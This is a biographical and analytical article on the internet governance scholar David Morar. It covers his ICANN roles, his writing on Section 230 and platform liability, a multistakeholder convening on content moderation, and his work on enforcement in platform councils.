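# David Morar: internet governance scholar and technology policy analyst

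## Education, fellowships and work in internet governance

David Morar is a public policy scholar who studies how the internet's institutions govern themselves. He has also written on the liability of online platforms, data privacy and AI regulation. He did much of his later work at the Open Technology Institute (OTI), the technology policy programme of the Washington think tank New America, though his social media profile indicates that he has since left civil society for a company. New America lists a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Bucharest, a master's in international affairs from Pennsylvania State University and a PhD in public policy from George Mason University in Virginia.

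### Internet governance, with ICANN as the example

Internet governance is the management of what internet users have to share: names and addresses, technical standards, security, and some of the rules about what people may do online. DeNardis and Raymond (2013), in *Thinking Clearly about Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, group the network's security and stability with environmental protection and human rights as problems that no country can solve alone. Most people never see this work. Private industry and new global institutions do much of it, as Laura DeNardis explained in the Carnegie Council's *The Global War for Internet Governance*, and its technical complexity unintentionally hides it from the public.

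The best-known of those institutions is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). When someone types example.org into a browser, the computer has to find the numerical address of a machine that holds the site. The search starts from the root zone, a short master list of who runs .org, .com and every other ending. The operator of .org keeps the next list, which leads to the servers for example.org, and those servers return the address. The system works only if each name has a single holder, because two rival lists for .org would send people who typed the same name to different places.

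ICANN coordinates the top level of the domain name system. It also signs contracts with the companies that operate domain endings such as .com and with those that sell names to the public. A seller that breaks its contract can lose the right to sell. *ICANN See Clearly Now* (Taylor, 2017) recounts that ICANN has been a private nonprofit corporation since 1998. The US government gave up its formal control in 2016. Scholars call arrangements like this private governance because a non-state body, rather than a parliament, both makes the rules and enforces them.

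ICANN is also the standard example of multistakeholder governance, in which industry, civil society and governments are supposed to take part in rule-making on equal terms. In practice, their roles are less equal. The Generic Names Supporting Organization, a body within ICANN, develops policy for domain endings such as .com. Companies that sell domain names, other businesses and non-commercial users each have a group in the organization and seats on its council. Governments sit on a separate committee that advises ICANN's board.

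Researchers have been fairly critical of the multistakeholder model. In *Multistakeholderism*, Raymond and DeNardis (2015) compared three cases from internet governance with others from securities regulation and corporate social responsibility, and found that internet governance often falls short of its multistakeholder rhetoric. Hofmann, in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, starts from the puzzle that the approach has become a template for legitimate governance even though scholars keep criticizing its poor performance.

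Private governance need not involve stakeholders. A social media company that writes its own rules on hate speech and applies them to its users is governing privately, and it may consult nobody. The everyday form is content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what users post. The definition is contested. Inserra (2024), in *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, defines moderation as the policies and practices through which companies express their own preferences and build the online space that suits their interests. Anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted much of the basis for Inserra's conclusion that government interference harms the companies' rights.

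The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin took a different view. *Research Clinic Americas*, an HIIG project in which Morar was a fellow, describes platforms as "legislators, enforcers and adjudicators of online speech rules", which naturally raises the question of which public values those rules should serve. Morar's own vocabulary is closer to this view. HIIG introduced him as a student of private governance mechanisms, "multistakeholder or otherwise", and Tech Policy Press' *David Morar* likewise gives private governance structures as his academic subject. This vocabulary doesn't commit him to state regulation of platforms, since one can think that a company governs and still want someone other than the state to check it.

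### The dissertation

Before he worked on platforms, Morar did his doctoral work on international internet governance institutions. The only public accounts of it are one sentence in each of two biographies. Neither gives the dissertation's title or year, names the institutions he studied, or reports what he found.

The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg that hosted Morar in 2021, said his study covered novel governance structures, particularly multistakeholderism, and their application to emerging technologies, with case studies of internet governance institutions. According to HIIG, the study examined how "the human factor" affects the other fundamental building blocks of such institutions.

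HIIG did not say what the other blocks are. The likely candidates are the formal parts of an institution, such as its charter, voting rules, mandate and criteria for who may take part. If so, the thesis would be that the same charter produces different results depending on who takes part, how long they stay and whom they know. That would bear on Hofmann's puzzle, since a multistakeholder body with sound rules could still disappoint if too few people were willing to take part. But this interpretation is based on one sentence, and Morar may have argued something narrower.

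The date of his doctorate is also uncertain. An ICANNWiki entry from about 2017 lists him as a PhD student at George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government, and his biographies included the doctorate by 2019 or 2020.

### Fellow and committee member at ICANN

While still a student, Morar began attending ICANN's meetings as a fellow. ICANN holds several public meetings a year, and its fellowship helps people attend who otherwise might not. For ICANN58, in Copenhagen in March 2017, an independent committee chose 56 fellows from 424 applications, according to ICANN (2016). The programme gave priority to people who came from underserved communities, were in financial need, or would add diversity of region, sector or experience. For 35 of the 56, it was their first ICANN meeting.

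Morar already had some experience in the field, having been responsible for the internet governance session at State of the Net 2017, a technology policy conference in Washington. He later held fellowships at ICANN61 in San Juan (2018) and ICANN64 in Kobe (2019), which ICANNWiki also records. Repeat fellowships were fairly common, and fourteen of the Copenhagen group were alumni of the programme, nine of whom coached newcomers. ICANN (2019) sought people interested or already engaged in its policy work, the running of the domain name system and the security of the internet. Fellowships offer a way into that work but do not give fellows a vote.

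His next role did carry some responsibility, but his biographies disagree about what it was. The confusion comes from the similar names of the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) and the Non-Commercial User Constituency (NCUC), which is part of it. The NCSG represents non-commercial interests in the policy-making organisation described above. Its two constituencies are the NCUC, which brings together civil society organisations and individuals, and the Not-for-Profit Operational Concerns Constituency (NPOC), which represents nonprofits on matters that affect their operations.

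NCUC's executive committee has a chair and one member for each of five world regions. ICANN's *NCUC ExComm Elections Results* lists its duties as administration, outreach to new and existing members, and dealings with ICANN's staff and community. The NCSG has a separate executive committee, whose seats the constituencies fill. It handles membership and administration for the whole group and leaves policy positions to a policy committee. Badii (2017), in *Results for NCUC appointments to NCSG Committees*, announced NCUC's choices for the NCSG's policy, executive and finance committees. Kerr (2020), in *Our new representatives at the NCSG EC*, congratulated the two people NPOC was sending to the executive committee.

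Morar sat on the NCSG's executive committee as a representative of NCUC, which had two seats to fill in November 2020. Robin Gross, who held one, had reapplied, and Morar was the only applicant for the other, which NCUC's chair, Raphaël Beauregard-Lacroix, had held (Beauregard-Lacroix, 2020, *Applications for NCUC representative to the NCSG EC*). The next day, Beauregard-Lacroix announced that both candidates had their seats (Beauregard-Lacroix, 2020, *NCUC representatives to the NCSG EC*).

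The Hans Bredow Institute's biography instead lists Morar as a member of NCUC's own executive committee, but NCUC's records don't support this. The June 2020 election produced a chair and four regional members, with nobody for North America. In November, Beauregard-Lacroix (2020) reported in *NCUC EC North American seat* that the committee had called for applicants and given the empty seat to Ken Herman. The biography most likely confuses NCUC, which sent Morar, with the NCSG committee he sat on. ICANNWiki and ICANN's *NCSG Leadership Team-Current* both list him on the NCSG committee.

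Morar's departure date is harder to establish. ICANN's leadership page lists him alongside a policy committee member whose term began in 2022, so he served until at least then. On 31 October 2023, Akinmoyeje wrote in *NCUC EC Rep Appointment (urgent)* that NCUC's two representatives had been in place for a while and that it was time to reappoint them, but did not name them in that passage. By December 2025, other people held both seats, and Donkor (2025) named them in *Announcement of NCUC appointments to NCSG EC and PC*.

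NCUC gave Morar a close view of his dissertation's subject, the human factor, although nothing public ties the dissertation to NCUC. The group has careful voting rules, which give an individual one vote, a small organisation two and a large one four, but it appeared to be short of volunteers. The 2020 election left a regional seat empty, and each of the two NCSG seats drew a single candidate. That year's call for nominations asked for committed volunteers with a few hours a week to spare.

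### Affiliations, 2016 to 2025

Outside ICANN, Morar has held many titles, often several at once, and his biographies go out of date quickly. GISWatch's *David Morar* dates from 2019 or 2020. The Hans Bredow Institute's text is from early 2021, though someone updated its opening sentence after he left. Lawfare's *David Morar* is undated but fits 2021. The fuller ICANNWiki entry was written after his time at New York University (NYU), so in 2021 or later, and the New America page is a copy from 2025. The table lists his main affiliations in order. In the table, "by" means that he held the title at that point, but the biography doesn't give his start date.

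| Date | Organisation | Title | Kind | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Internet Education Foundation | Google Policy Fellow | Fellowship | ICANNWiki |
| 2017 | Global Network Initiative | Google Policy Fellow | Fellowship | ICANNWiki |
| Before the George Washington post | Data for Democracy | Policy manager | Staff title, pay unclear | GISWatch |
| By 2019 or 2020 | George Washington University | Visiting scholar | Visiting title | GISWatch |
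| By early 2021 | NYU Steinhardt | Postdoctoral fellow in data policy | Postdoctoral post | Hans Bredow Institute |
| January to September 2021 | Hans Bredow Institute | Virtual guest researcher | Visiting title | Hans Bredow Institute |
| By about 2021, still listed in 2025 | Schar School, George Mason University | Visiting scholar | Visiting title | Lawfare, New America |
| By about 2021, still listed in 2025 | Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), Rio de Janeiro | Visiting professor | Visiting title | Lawfare, New America |
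| Listed in 2025 | R Street Institute | None given | Affiliation | New America |

The Google fellowships placed him with organisations that work on internet policy. His placement at the Global Network Initiative was closely related to his doctoral subject, because the organisation is a multistakeholder body in which technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors work on free expression and privacy.

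As policy manager at Data for Democracy, he worked on disinformation and the ethics of data science. It's not clear whether he was paid, since the National Endowment for Democracy's *Forum Q&A* described the organisation in 2017 as a volunteer collective of 1,800 data scientists and technologists. An author index lists related conference papers from these years under the name *David Morar*, including a 2017 paper on file formats in open government data and a 2019 paper on detecting and disrupting disinformation.

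Morar held a visiting position at George Washington University's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub and, in the same period, was a curator for Digital Watch, a service of the Geneva-based DiploFoundation. The hub has taught policymakers, journalists and the public about data governance since 2019, according to *Susan Aaronson*, ITIF's profile of the hub's director.

Morar's most substantial academic post appears to have been at NYU, where he was a founding fellow of the Digital Interests Lab. NYU Steinhardt's *Digital Interests Lab Funded by Microsoft* describes the lab as exploring public accountability for new data technology. He helped lead its governance initiative and the accompanying event series, which the lab created with Yale Law School's Information Society Project. The series announcement, *Governing Conversations* (2021), called governance scholarship a "consequential but poorly-defined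 space". The organisers wanted scholars to have time to reflect without a news event or an academic paper as the pretext.

In early 2021, alongside that post, Morar was a fellow of New America's Public Interest Technology project and a researcher with universities in Timișoara, Romania, and Paraíba, Brazil. He was also a guest of the Hans Bredow Institute, where he was to work with the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann. Visiting and associate titles usually mean access and collaboration with little or no salary, so the number of titles is a poor measure of how he spent his time.

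FGV's Center for Technology and Society is in Rio de Janeiro, according to New America and HIIG's entry for the centre's director, Luca Belli. ICANNWiki incorrectly places it in São Paulo. Morar worked with R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, on a multistakeholder convening about content moderation, but the New America page lists R Street without a title for him. After NYU he joined OTI as a policy fellow and later became a senior policy analyst there.

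## Writing on platform liability and Section 230, 2020 to 2023

Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of an online service for what its users post. Morar began writing about it in 2020 for Brookings, a Washington think tank, while lawmakers in the US, Brazil and Europe were trying to change the rules. He contributed to four commentaries there in two years and returned to the subject at OTI in December 2023. He is consistently wary of making platforms liable, and writes less about what should happen to people whom platforms fail.

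Morar appears to have written the first commentary, Brookings' *Online content moderation lessons from outside the US*, with Bruna Santos, a Brazilian digital rights activist. It discloses that she helped draft Brazil's internet law and that Morar signed a 2019 set of principles for US lawmakers. Open Government Partnership's *Bruna Martins dos Santos* also mentions her work on the law.

### Three models, and a Brazilian variant

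Suppose a user falsely writes that a named shopkeeper steals from customers, and the shopkeeper reports the post to the platform. The post is defamatory, so the shopkeeper can in principle sue its author. Whether the platform must act depends on the country.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks the shopkeeper's suit against the platform, even if the platform read the complaint and ignored it. A second provision protects the platform if it chooses to remove the post. ITIF's *How Other Countries Have Dealt With Intermediary Liability* (2021) lists the main exceptions as federal criminal law, sex trafficking law and intellectual property law, none of which helps the shopkeeper.

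The EU's E-commerce Directive of 2000 protects a platform from liability for a user's post as long as the platform doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must remove unlawful content quickly or lose that protection, and a court can then decide whether it owes the person harmed anything under national law. India's IT Act of 2000 also makes protection conditional, and India added conditions in 2011.

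Germany's *Network Enforcement Act* (2017), known as NetzDG, added fines to the safe harbour. It required social networks to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. The shopkeeper's case probably falls under the seven-day limit, since nobody can tell from the post whether the accusation is true. The law allowed even more time where legality depended on facts, as The Future of Free Speech (2023) pointed out, and only systematic failure could lead to a penalty. The maximum fine was €50 million, according to the Library of Congress (2017), and the Justice Ministry needed a court decision before it could fine a company over content it considered illegal. Any fine went to the state, so the most the shopkeeper could get under NetzDG was removal of the post.

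Under Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, a platform owed damages for most content only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Someone who objected to a post had to persuade a judge first, which is slower but leaves the question of legality to someone qualified to answer it.

Morar and Santos oversimplified the deadlines for acting on individuals' complaints. They gave Germany's as 24 hours, which leaves out the seven-day rule, and France's as one hour, which is wrong. Blocman (2020) explained in *Constitutional Council blocks online hate law* that the one-hour limit covered terrorist material and child sexual abuse material that the authorities had flagged. Platforms had 24 hours to act on manifestly illegal hate speech that users reported, the same as in Germany.

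### NetzDG as the default

Brookings published *The push for content moderation legislation around the world* later in 2020. It's less clear whether Santos worked on this one. Morar argues that lawmakers who felt they had to do something copied NetzDG unless open debate or impartial fact-finding stopped them. He counted 13 countries that had approved similar laws by December 2019. *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a report on NetzDG's influence abroad, added entries for eleven more countries in autumn 2020, including Brazil and Turkey.

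Brazil is his best example of scrutiny changing legislation. The first drafts of its "fake news" bill mirrored NetzDG. After strong criticism and online public hearings, one chamber passed a version that regulated platforms mainly through transparency reports, disclosure of political content and appeals against moderation decisions.

His American example is the EARN IT Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material. The original draft would have made platforms liable for such material whether or not they knew about it, and would have removed their protection if they ignored a government commission's "best practices". The version that cleared a Senate committee in July 2020 dropped the new standard and made the practices optional, but exposed platforms to state laws on such material.

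The bill did get weaker, but it is a poor example of copying NetzDG because, as Morar described it, it put immunity at risk and had no removal deadlines or fines for missing them. He seems to have refined the point later in Brookings' *Legislative efforts and policy frameworks within the Section 230 debate* (2021), where he and Chris Riley still called NetzDG a de facto standard but observed that American proposals more often apply only after a court finds the content illegal.

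France poses a different problem for Morar. It had a well-researched government report on moderation but still passed a strict law, which he blamed on the pandemic. The Conseil constitutionnel stopped the law. In *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020* (2020), the judges reasoned that a platform would have 24 hours to check every reported post against a long list of offences, some of which depend on context. It would risk a €250,000 fine for each failure, starting with the first. A platform in that position would remove whatever users reported, lawful or not.

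This is the best support for Morar's worry about excessive takedowns, although it applies less strongly to NetzDG, which tolerated isolated mistakes. The German evidence is harder to interpret. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* describes a study of 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in which 99.7% of the deleted comments in Germany were legal. But the share was at least 87.5% on both platforms in all three countries, and neither France nor Sweden had NetzDG. Platforms' own rules ban much lawful speech, so most of these deletions might have happened without the law.

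### General monitoring and the later laws

In the first article, Morar and Santos recommended most firmly that the US not require platforms to monitor all content proactively. They argued mostly from precedent, noting that even the EU had avoided such a duty and that high courts elsewhere had struck down similar rules. One could add the practical objection that a platform with a duty to search would face the shopkeeper problem for every post it hosts, with no complaints to narrow the search.

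The EU has since taken the same side. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to all online platforms since February 2024, keeps the ban on general monitoring in Article 8. It also replaced NetzDG and has no equivalent of the 24-hour deadline, so the model that Morar feared would spread everywhere no longer applies in the country where it began. The German organisation HateAid wrote in *Mixed feelings* (2024) that the change brought setbacks for German users. The DSA still places heavy demands on the largest platforms, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Mendel (2023), of the Centre for Law and Democracy, called its measures extremely detailed and far-reaching.

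In Brazil, by contrast, the government proposed a new text for the same "fake news" bill in 2023 and looked again at NetzDG, along with the DSA and a British bill, according to Access Now's *Settled human rights standards as building blocks for platform accountability and regulation* (2023). The published version included a duty of care and new exceptions to the Marco Civil's liability rule, so whatever public scrutiny had achieved in 2020 did not last.

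In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court held Article 19 of the Marco Civil partially unconstitutional (Görgen, 2025, *Brazil Has a Bridge to Defending the Internet*). Under that article, platforms were generally liable for user content only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. A platform can now be liable for much unlawful content once a user has notified it, though liability for defamation still requires a court order. Morar and Santos had cited high courts as a check on heavy-handed rules, but in this case a high court itself widened liability under a law they had presented as a landmark.

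### The guide to the Section 230 debate

By 2021 Morar was concentrating on the American law, Section 230. He wrote *A guide for conceptualizing the debate over Section 230* for Brookings with Riley, a senior fellow at R Street who was later his co-author on a report about content moderation. The guide compares the debate to "a shouting match between strangers with earmuffs" and tries to clarify what people were arguing about.

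In Riley and Morar's scheme, individual harms fall on particular users: harassment, discrimination, loss of privacy, and the sense that an algorithm has taken over one's choices. Generalised harms include misinformation and two opposite beliefs about political bias. Riley and Morar cite a survey in which 90% of Republicans thought social media companies intentionally censor on political grounds, although a New York University report had found conservative voices thriving on the platforms. Progressives often think the companies fail to punish rule-breakers because they fear a conservative backlash. The last group, policy challenges, covers obstacles to any reform, such as constitutional limits on regulating speech, companies' secrecy about their ranking systems, and the power of a few firms.

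Sorting the complaints this way is useful because several have little to do with liability. Changing Section 230 wouldn't by itself stop a company from collecting data, and no single amendment could satisfy both sides of the dispute over bias. Riley and Morar conclude that reform will never succeed without a clear understanding of online harms. They ask people to understand each other's concerns, even if they disagree about which harm matters most.

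Even that modest condition is too strong if success means passing a law. Congress had already passed FOSTA-SESTA without much mutual understanding, removing the immunity for sex trafficking. Riley and Morar wrote later in 2021 that the law had made sex work significantly more dangerous, so they would presumably count it as a failure. Their claim makes more sense if success means good reform.

Someone harassed online by a stranger might reply that she needs a court to hear her case, not a theory of online harm. The guide argues that Section 230 is not the "proximate cause" of any of these harms. That is true of the harassment itself, since somebody else wrote the posts, but she is also complaining that she reported them, the company did nothing, and the law prevents her from suing it. Consumer Reports' *CR's Section 230 2020 Legislative Round-Up* adds that without the threat of litigation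 costs, companies have more room to ignore the harm their products enable.

Morar and Riley concede most of this. They accept that courts typically dismiss such claims because of Section 230, that "reasonable minds" could want platforms to carry more of the burden, and that small platforms can be among the worst offenders. They then move on to the next harm without offering a remedy. A guide to a debate perhaps doesn't have to offer one, but this is the complaint on their list most directly about immunity, and their sorting leaves it mostly unanswered.

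Riley and Morar came closer to an answer in their September 2021 survey of reform bills. One proposal, from Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, would protect only platforms that behave reasonably and let judges decide case by case what counts as reasonable. Riley and Morar feared that any such standard could forbid desirable behaviour or permit irresponsible behaviour, and would soon be out of date. These are real risks, but the two didn't weigh them against the harm to people whose cases never get heard.

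### The defence of public interest organisations

In December 2023, Morar defended Section 230 outright in *Making the Internet Work for Everyone*, an essay for New America's magazine The Thread. He argued that critics aim at the largest companies and forget that Wikipedia and the Internet Archive depend on the same protection. A nonprofit that had to defend its decisions about content in court could run out of money even if it won every case.

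The essay drew on a June 2023 event that OTI held with the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's parent organisation, which had a stake in the question. New America's *Section 230 and the Public Interest* (2023) lists speakers from Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and a research libraries' association, as well as Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230.

Morar admits in the essay that online harms fall mainly on historically disenfranchised groups and that the law requires little of platforms. He worries that reform would also silence those groups, who have used lightly regulated platforms to find each other and organise.

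The argument about legal costs works well against repeal but less well against narrower changes, and Morar doesn't distinguish between the two. Lawmakers can exempt nonprofits. NetzDG, which he had called draconian, applied only to for-profit platforms, so it didn't cover Wikipedia. Issue One's *Updating the Internet* proposes removing immunity for a platform's design choices, which would mostly affect services that rank and recommend posts. The proposal would also let courts consider whether a platform knew or should have known about unlawful activity it had facilitated, which could well affect Wikipedia.

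Morar's alternatives are a federal privacy law, accountability for algorithms, and competition policy. Each addresses an item on the 2021 list, but none obviously gives the harassed user a claim against the platform that ignored her.

He held the same position in May 2024, when a proposal in Congress would have set an expiry date for the law. In the Open Technology Institute's *Congress Should Not Sunset Section 230, Says OTI* (2024), he warned that without it platforms might either over-censor or under-moderate. Both predictions follow from the legal situation before Section 230 passed in 1996. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that a service became liable for users' posts by trying to moderate them, so a cautious company could either remove anything risky or stop moderating altogether.

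Section 230 was still in force in February 2026, and the debate over repealing it continued. The Cato Institute opposed repeal for reasons similar to Morar's, including costs that small companies couldn't absorb. Farid Johnson (2026), of the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise preferred reforms that would give users more privacy, transparency and control.

Congress had meanwhile acted without changing Section 230 immunity. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without a person's consent once that person reports them. It covers a narrow class of content and requires no general monitoring, but it brings a removal deadline like Germany's into American law. It also gets the images taken down quickly, which the privacy and competition laws Morar prefers might not do.

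## Testing multistakeholder methods on content moderation, 2021 to 2023

While writing for Brookings, Morar also worked with Riley to test whether the multistakeholder methods of internet governance could work for content moderation. R Street hosted the experiment and the Knight Foundation funded it, apparently from a $1 million grant. The grant was also meant to improve the government's technology policymaking, according to R Street Institute's *Knight Invests $6 Million In Research On The Future Of Us Technology*.

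### The R Street convening

*Applying Multi-Stakeholder Internet Governance to Online Content Management*, by Riley and Morar, describes their original plan for participants to agree on voluntary standards for the whole industry. Government, industry, civil society and journalists would each form a stakeholder group. The organisers would pick the first members for diversity. Others could then volunteer, subject to their peers' approval, and the organisers could veto a volunteer only with a written explanation. Four working groups would each take one issue and do most of their work by email, and everyone would meet five times, for a day each time. The participants would decide what to produce.

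The pandemic prevented most of this. The first meeting, held on Zoom on 29 January 2021, lasted a little over an hour. Two conveners met 13 participants, six from industry organisations and seven from civil society and academia. A slightly larger group met on 6 April to comment on a text the conveners had drafted from the earlier discussion and one-on-one conversations. To spare participants work, the conveners took over control of the agenda and the output.

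The conveners also left government out. Riley and Morar defend this by arguing that a multistakeholder process doesn't need every stakeholder, and that without officials the group could discuss basic issues instead of legislation. That may have been sensible for two short meetings. But a few pages earlier they include government in their definition of multistakeholder governance, and they observe that two new trade associations for trust and safety work don't fit the concept. By that definition, their own process doesn't fit it either. It was closer to an expert consultation, and we can't learn much from it about how officials and companies would have dealt with each other.

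After the April meeting, R Street put the draft online for public comment, an idea the conveners took from NETmundial, a 2014 internet governance meeting that had opened its closing statement to comments. Few people responded. The conveners added a simple web form and two public webinars. On 17 June, a law professor, a civil liberties advocate and the president of an industry association discussed harm and free expression at the first webinar, R Street Institute's *Free Speech, the Individual and Online Content Intermediation (Session 1)* (2021). The second, *Free Speech, Public Policy and the Technology Industry* (2021), on 14 July, covered the effects on companies and markets.

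### Four agreements and seven propositions

The participants agreed on four points:

- Nobody can prevent all online harm, so total prevention can't be the standard for successful moderation.
- Moderation doesn't resolve the hatred behind harmful posts. At best it makes online services less useful for spreading it.
- Automation has a positive role in moderation but isn't a complete solution.
- Automation brings its own risks to privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination.

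Most people who work on moderation would probably have accepted all four before the first meeting. The first does give some reason to object to actual legislation, since France's 2020 law would have exposed a platform to a fine for its first missed deadline. But the four fall far short of voluntary standards for an industry, and Riley and Morar say that consensus was no longer the main objective by this stage.

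Most of the report consists of seven propositions, which are topics for further attention, not recommendations. One covers down-ranking and other alternatives to removal. The table lists the other six, with one of the participants' arguments on each side.

| Proposition | An argument for | An argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed individual notices to users who break the rules | Notices teach people how to use the service, especially teenagers and newcomers | People who reported a post may fear retaliation |
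| Automated detection and classification of content | Software can halt a fast-spreading post until someone reviews it | Software reads context badly, and its errors hurt some groups more than others |
| Clearer and more specific content policies | Users can predict enforcement, and moderators can apply it more equally | Specific rules adapt badly to harms nobody foresaw |
| Friction, such as a prompt before sharing | A pause can stop a bad post before it appears | Less impulsive clicking means less advertising revenue |
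| Experiments with recommendation systems, and openness about how they weigh content | More choice for users would increase trust | Disclosure could supply material for lawsuits |
| A higher standard for paid content | The platform already has a direct relationship with whoever pays | Bad actors will disguise their payments |

Some participants didn't think lost advertising revenue counted as a drawback at all.

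Down-ranking shows how the propositions work. If a post is legal but breaks a platform's rule on medical misinformation, the platform can leave it up and show it lower in feeds and search results. People who look for the post can still find it, but few others will see it.

Participants liked this as a compromise that keeps legal speech available but limits how far it spreads. They thought it could help considerably with posts from bots, and also saw value in related measures such as labels, temporary limits on sharing and "time outs". Platforms can't carefully consider the context of every post, but they can at least vary their response with an account's reach.

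One objection to down-ranking is that it breeds suspicion. A user whose post gets few views may believe the platform secretly limited it, when the post just wasn't interesting. Someone whose post really was down-ranked may claim it would otherwise have earned a certain number of views or dollars, which is hard to disprove. There is also a legal objection, which matters most to American lawmakers. A law that requires platforms to demote content faces the same First Amendment scrutiny as one that requires them to delete it, so Congress can't avoid the constitutional problem by choosing the milder remedy.

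Participants left open whether a platform should tell users that it has down-ranked them. Search results have always risen and fallen without notice, but a deliberate intervention against one person's post seems to call for some due process. It isn't always clear whether a drop in ranking was deliberate, and the company may not have caused it, because some services let their communities influence ranking. This limits how much notice can ease users' suspicion, since it would reassure them only if they believed that no notice meant no intervention.

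Riley and Morar attribute all these opinions to the participants, not to themselves or R Street, so the propositions are poor evidence of Morar's own views on any particular remedy. However, the conveners chose the focus and wrote the drafts, so their judgement affected what the participants considered.

### Low turnout and the search for a convener

Riley and Morar described unprompted engagement as "fleeting, at best", though they thought the comments they received were good. They suggested that people may have found it hard to justify the time because nobody had promised that the work would influence legislation or company policy. They therefore proposed a larger process under a government body, perhaps the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on internet policy.

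The explanation is plausible, and NTIA's own record gives it some support. NTIA (2022) recounts that in 2018 the agency convened a group to develop an "ingredients list" for software, which would show companies what components their programs contained. Participants worked on it for about three years. Healthcare and medical device experts ran the first trial, and in 2021 an executive order required NTIA to publish minimum requirements for such lists. Nobody could have promised that order in 2018, so the participants evidently didn't need a binding commitment at the start. A government convener with some prospect of influence may have been enough. However, it is easier to agree on what to list in a piece of software than on which posts a platform should demote.

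There was reason to think NTIA might be interested. Benton Institute's *Commerce Department nominee advocates for Section 230 reform* reports that Gina Raimondo, at her confirmation hearing to lead the Commerce Department, said she would have NTIA "convene stakeholders" to work out changes to Section 230. But NTIA was an awkward choice as a neutral host, because its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2020) had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for new rules on the law, under an executive order titled "Preventing Online Censorship".

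NTIA does not appear to have taken up the proposal. Its closest effort concerned children. The agency published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) on behalf of a federal task force, asking for comments on the risks and benefits of online platforms for minors. NTIA's *Appendix C* (2024) records a public listening session the following January. Officials chose the questions, and all the task force's members came from government. Outsiders could submit their views but had no equal part in the decisions. Equal participation was the feature of internet governance that Riley and Morar most wanted to keep.

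A later attempt at a general process would have faced a worse political climate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Is Section 230 Going to Change?*, FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to "smash the censorship cartel", and platforms would have had little reason to see a federally convened process on moderation as neutral.

It's also unclear what a larger process would have achieved. In a Tech Policy Press article, *A Multi-Stakeholder Approach to Content Moderation Policy*, Hendrix (2021) praised the propositions but pointed out that such a small trial couldn't show how the method would scale. He asked Riley how it would have helped in October 2020, when Facebook and Twitter limited the spread of a New York Post story about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Twitter later reversed its decision and admitted that it had contradicted its own policies.

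Riley replied that most platforms try their best but work in isolation. Outside participants would give them better information in advance and some trust from civil society to draw on in a crisis. A platform would then be more likely to make a decision and stick to it. The decision might still be wrong, but it would express the company's values more clearly.

That benefit is modest but probably realistic. The question of scale remains open, and the benefit depends on companies that want good advice and will act on it. Morar's next work on the subject deals with companies that have reasons not to want such advice or act on it.

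### Enforcement in platform councils

A platform council, or social media council, is a body outside a platform's management that advises on or reviews its content rules. In *Platform://Democracy*, Kettemann and Schulz (2023) gathered more than 30 researchers to consider whether such councils could bring public values into private platforms. Morar, by then at OTI, contributed a short chapter, "Enforcement as a necessity in platform councils".

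Morar begins with companies' power to decide alone how their platforms work. Any council that changes this must take some of that power away, so he concludes that it needs enforcement. He defines enforcement very broadly, to include reporting, audits, certification, exclusion from the institution, and a right to rule that comes from the consent of the governed. He thinks a council with excellent enforcement could still fail for other reasons.

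The definition makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. A company may consent to the authority of a body that cannot punish it, so if either consent or sanctions is enough to count as enforcement, almost any council would have some form of enforcement.

Morar then draws warnings from other institutions. A company can join a weak scheme for publicity and change nothing. His example is the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment, though it has few ways to enforce them. Industry can also design or dominate the body that is supposed to check it. The industry-led Sustainable Forestry Initiative claims to represent stakeholders equally, but Morar considers its standards far less strict than those of the Forest Stewardship Council, which he also thinks is flawed.

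Morar's last warning is that weak bodies tend to stay weak. A council needs the company's agreement to gain new powers, but its existing powers can shrink. He cites the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN created after failing to take authority from ICANN. The forum produces no policy. It shows how a founding compromise can persist, but it is a weaker example of companies refusing to give up power, since by his own account the compromise came from a struggle between the UN system and the community around ICANN.

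Morar then considers Meta's Oversight Board, the best-known platform council. Meta has a contractual duty to follow the board's rulings on particular posts. It faces no penalty if it doesn't, but Morar expects that open defiance would make the arrangement collapse. The board can only advise on policy. He gives the example of cross-check, a Meta programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. In his account, the board learned from the press in 2021 that the company had lied about the programme. It issued an opinion in December 2022 but had no way to reprimand Meta. Morar thinks the board works properly as an outside judge of hard cases but fails to oversee the company, which still makes the important decisions about how its platforms operate.

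The obvious remedy is a stronger council, but Morar points out, against his own argument, that a company is less likely to agree to stronger enforcement. In a democracy, the branches of government check each other and citizens check them all, and in principle they share the aim of securing basic rights. A company has a duty to its shareholders that council members don't share, so it has little reason to give power to people with different incentives whom it cannot hold to account.

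Morar proposes giving companies a voice in the council's deliberations, or at least a way to complain that doesn't halt its work. His model is ICANN, where commercial interests have a nominally equal voting bloc on policy. The proposal is reasonable, but it is in tension with his warning about industry dominance, and he doesn't say how much of a voice would be too much.

The comparison with ICANN has another weakness. Companies that sell domain names depend on their contracts with ICANN, but a social media company needs nothing from a platform council and can refuse to create one or close the one it has.

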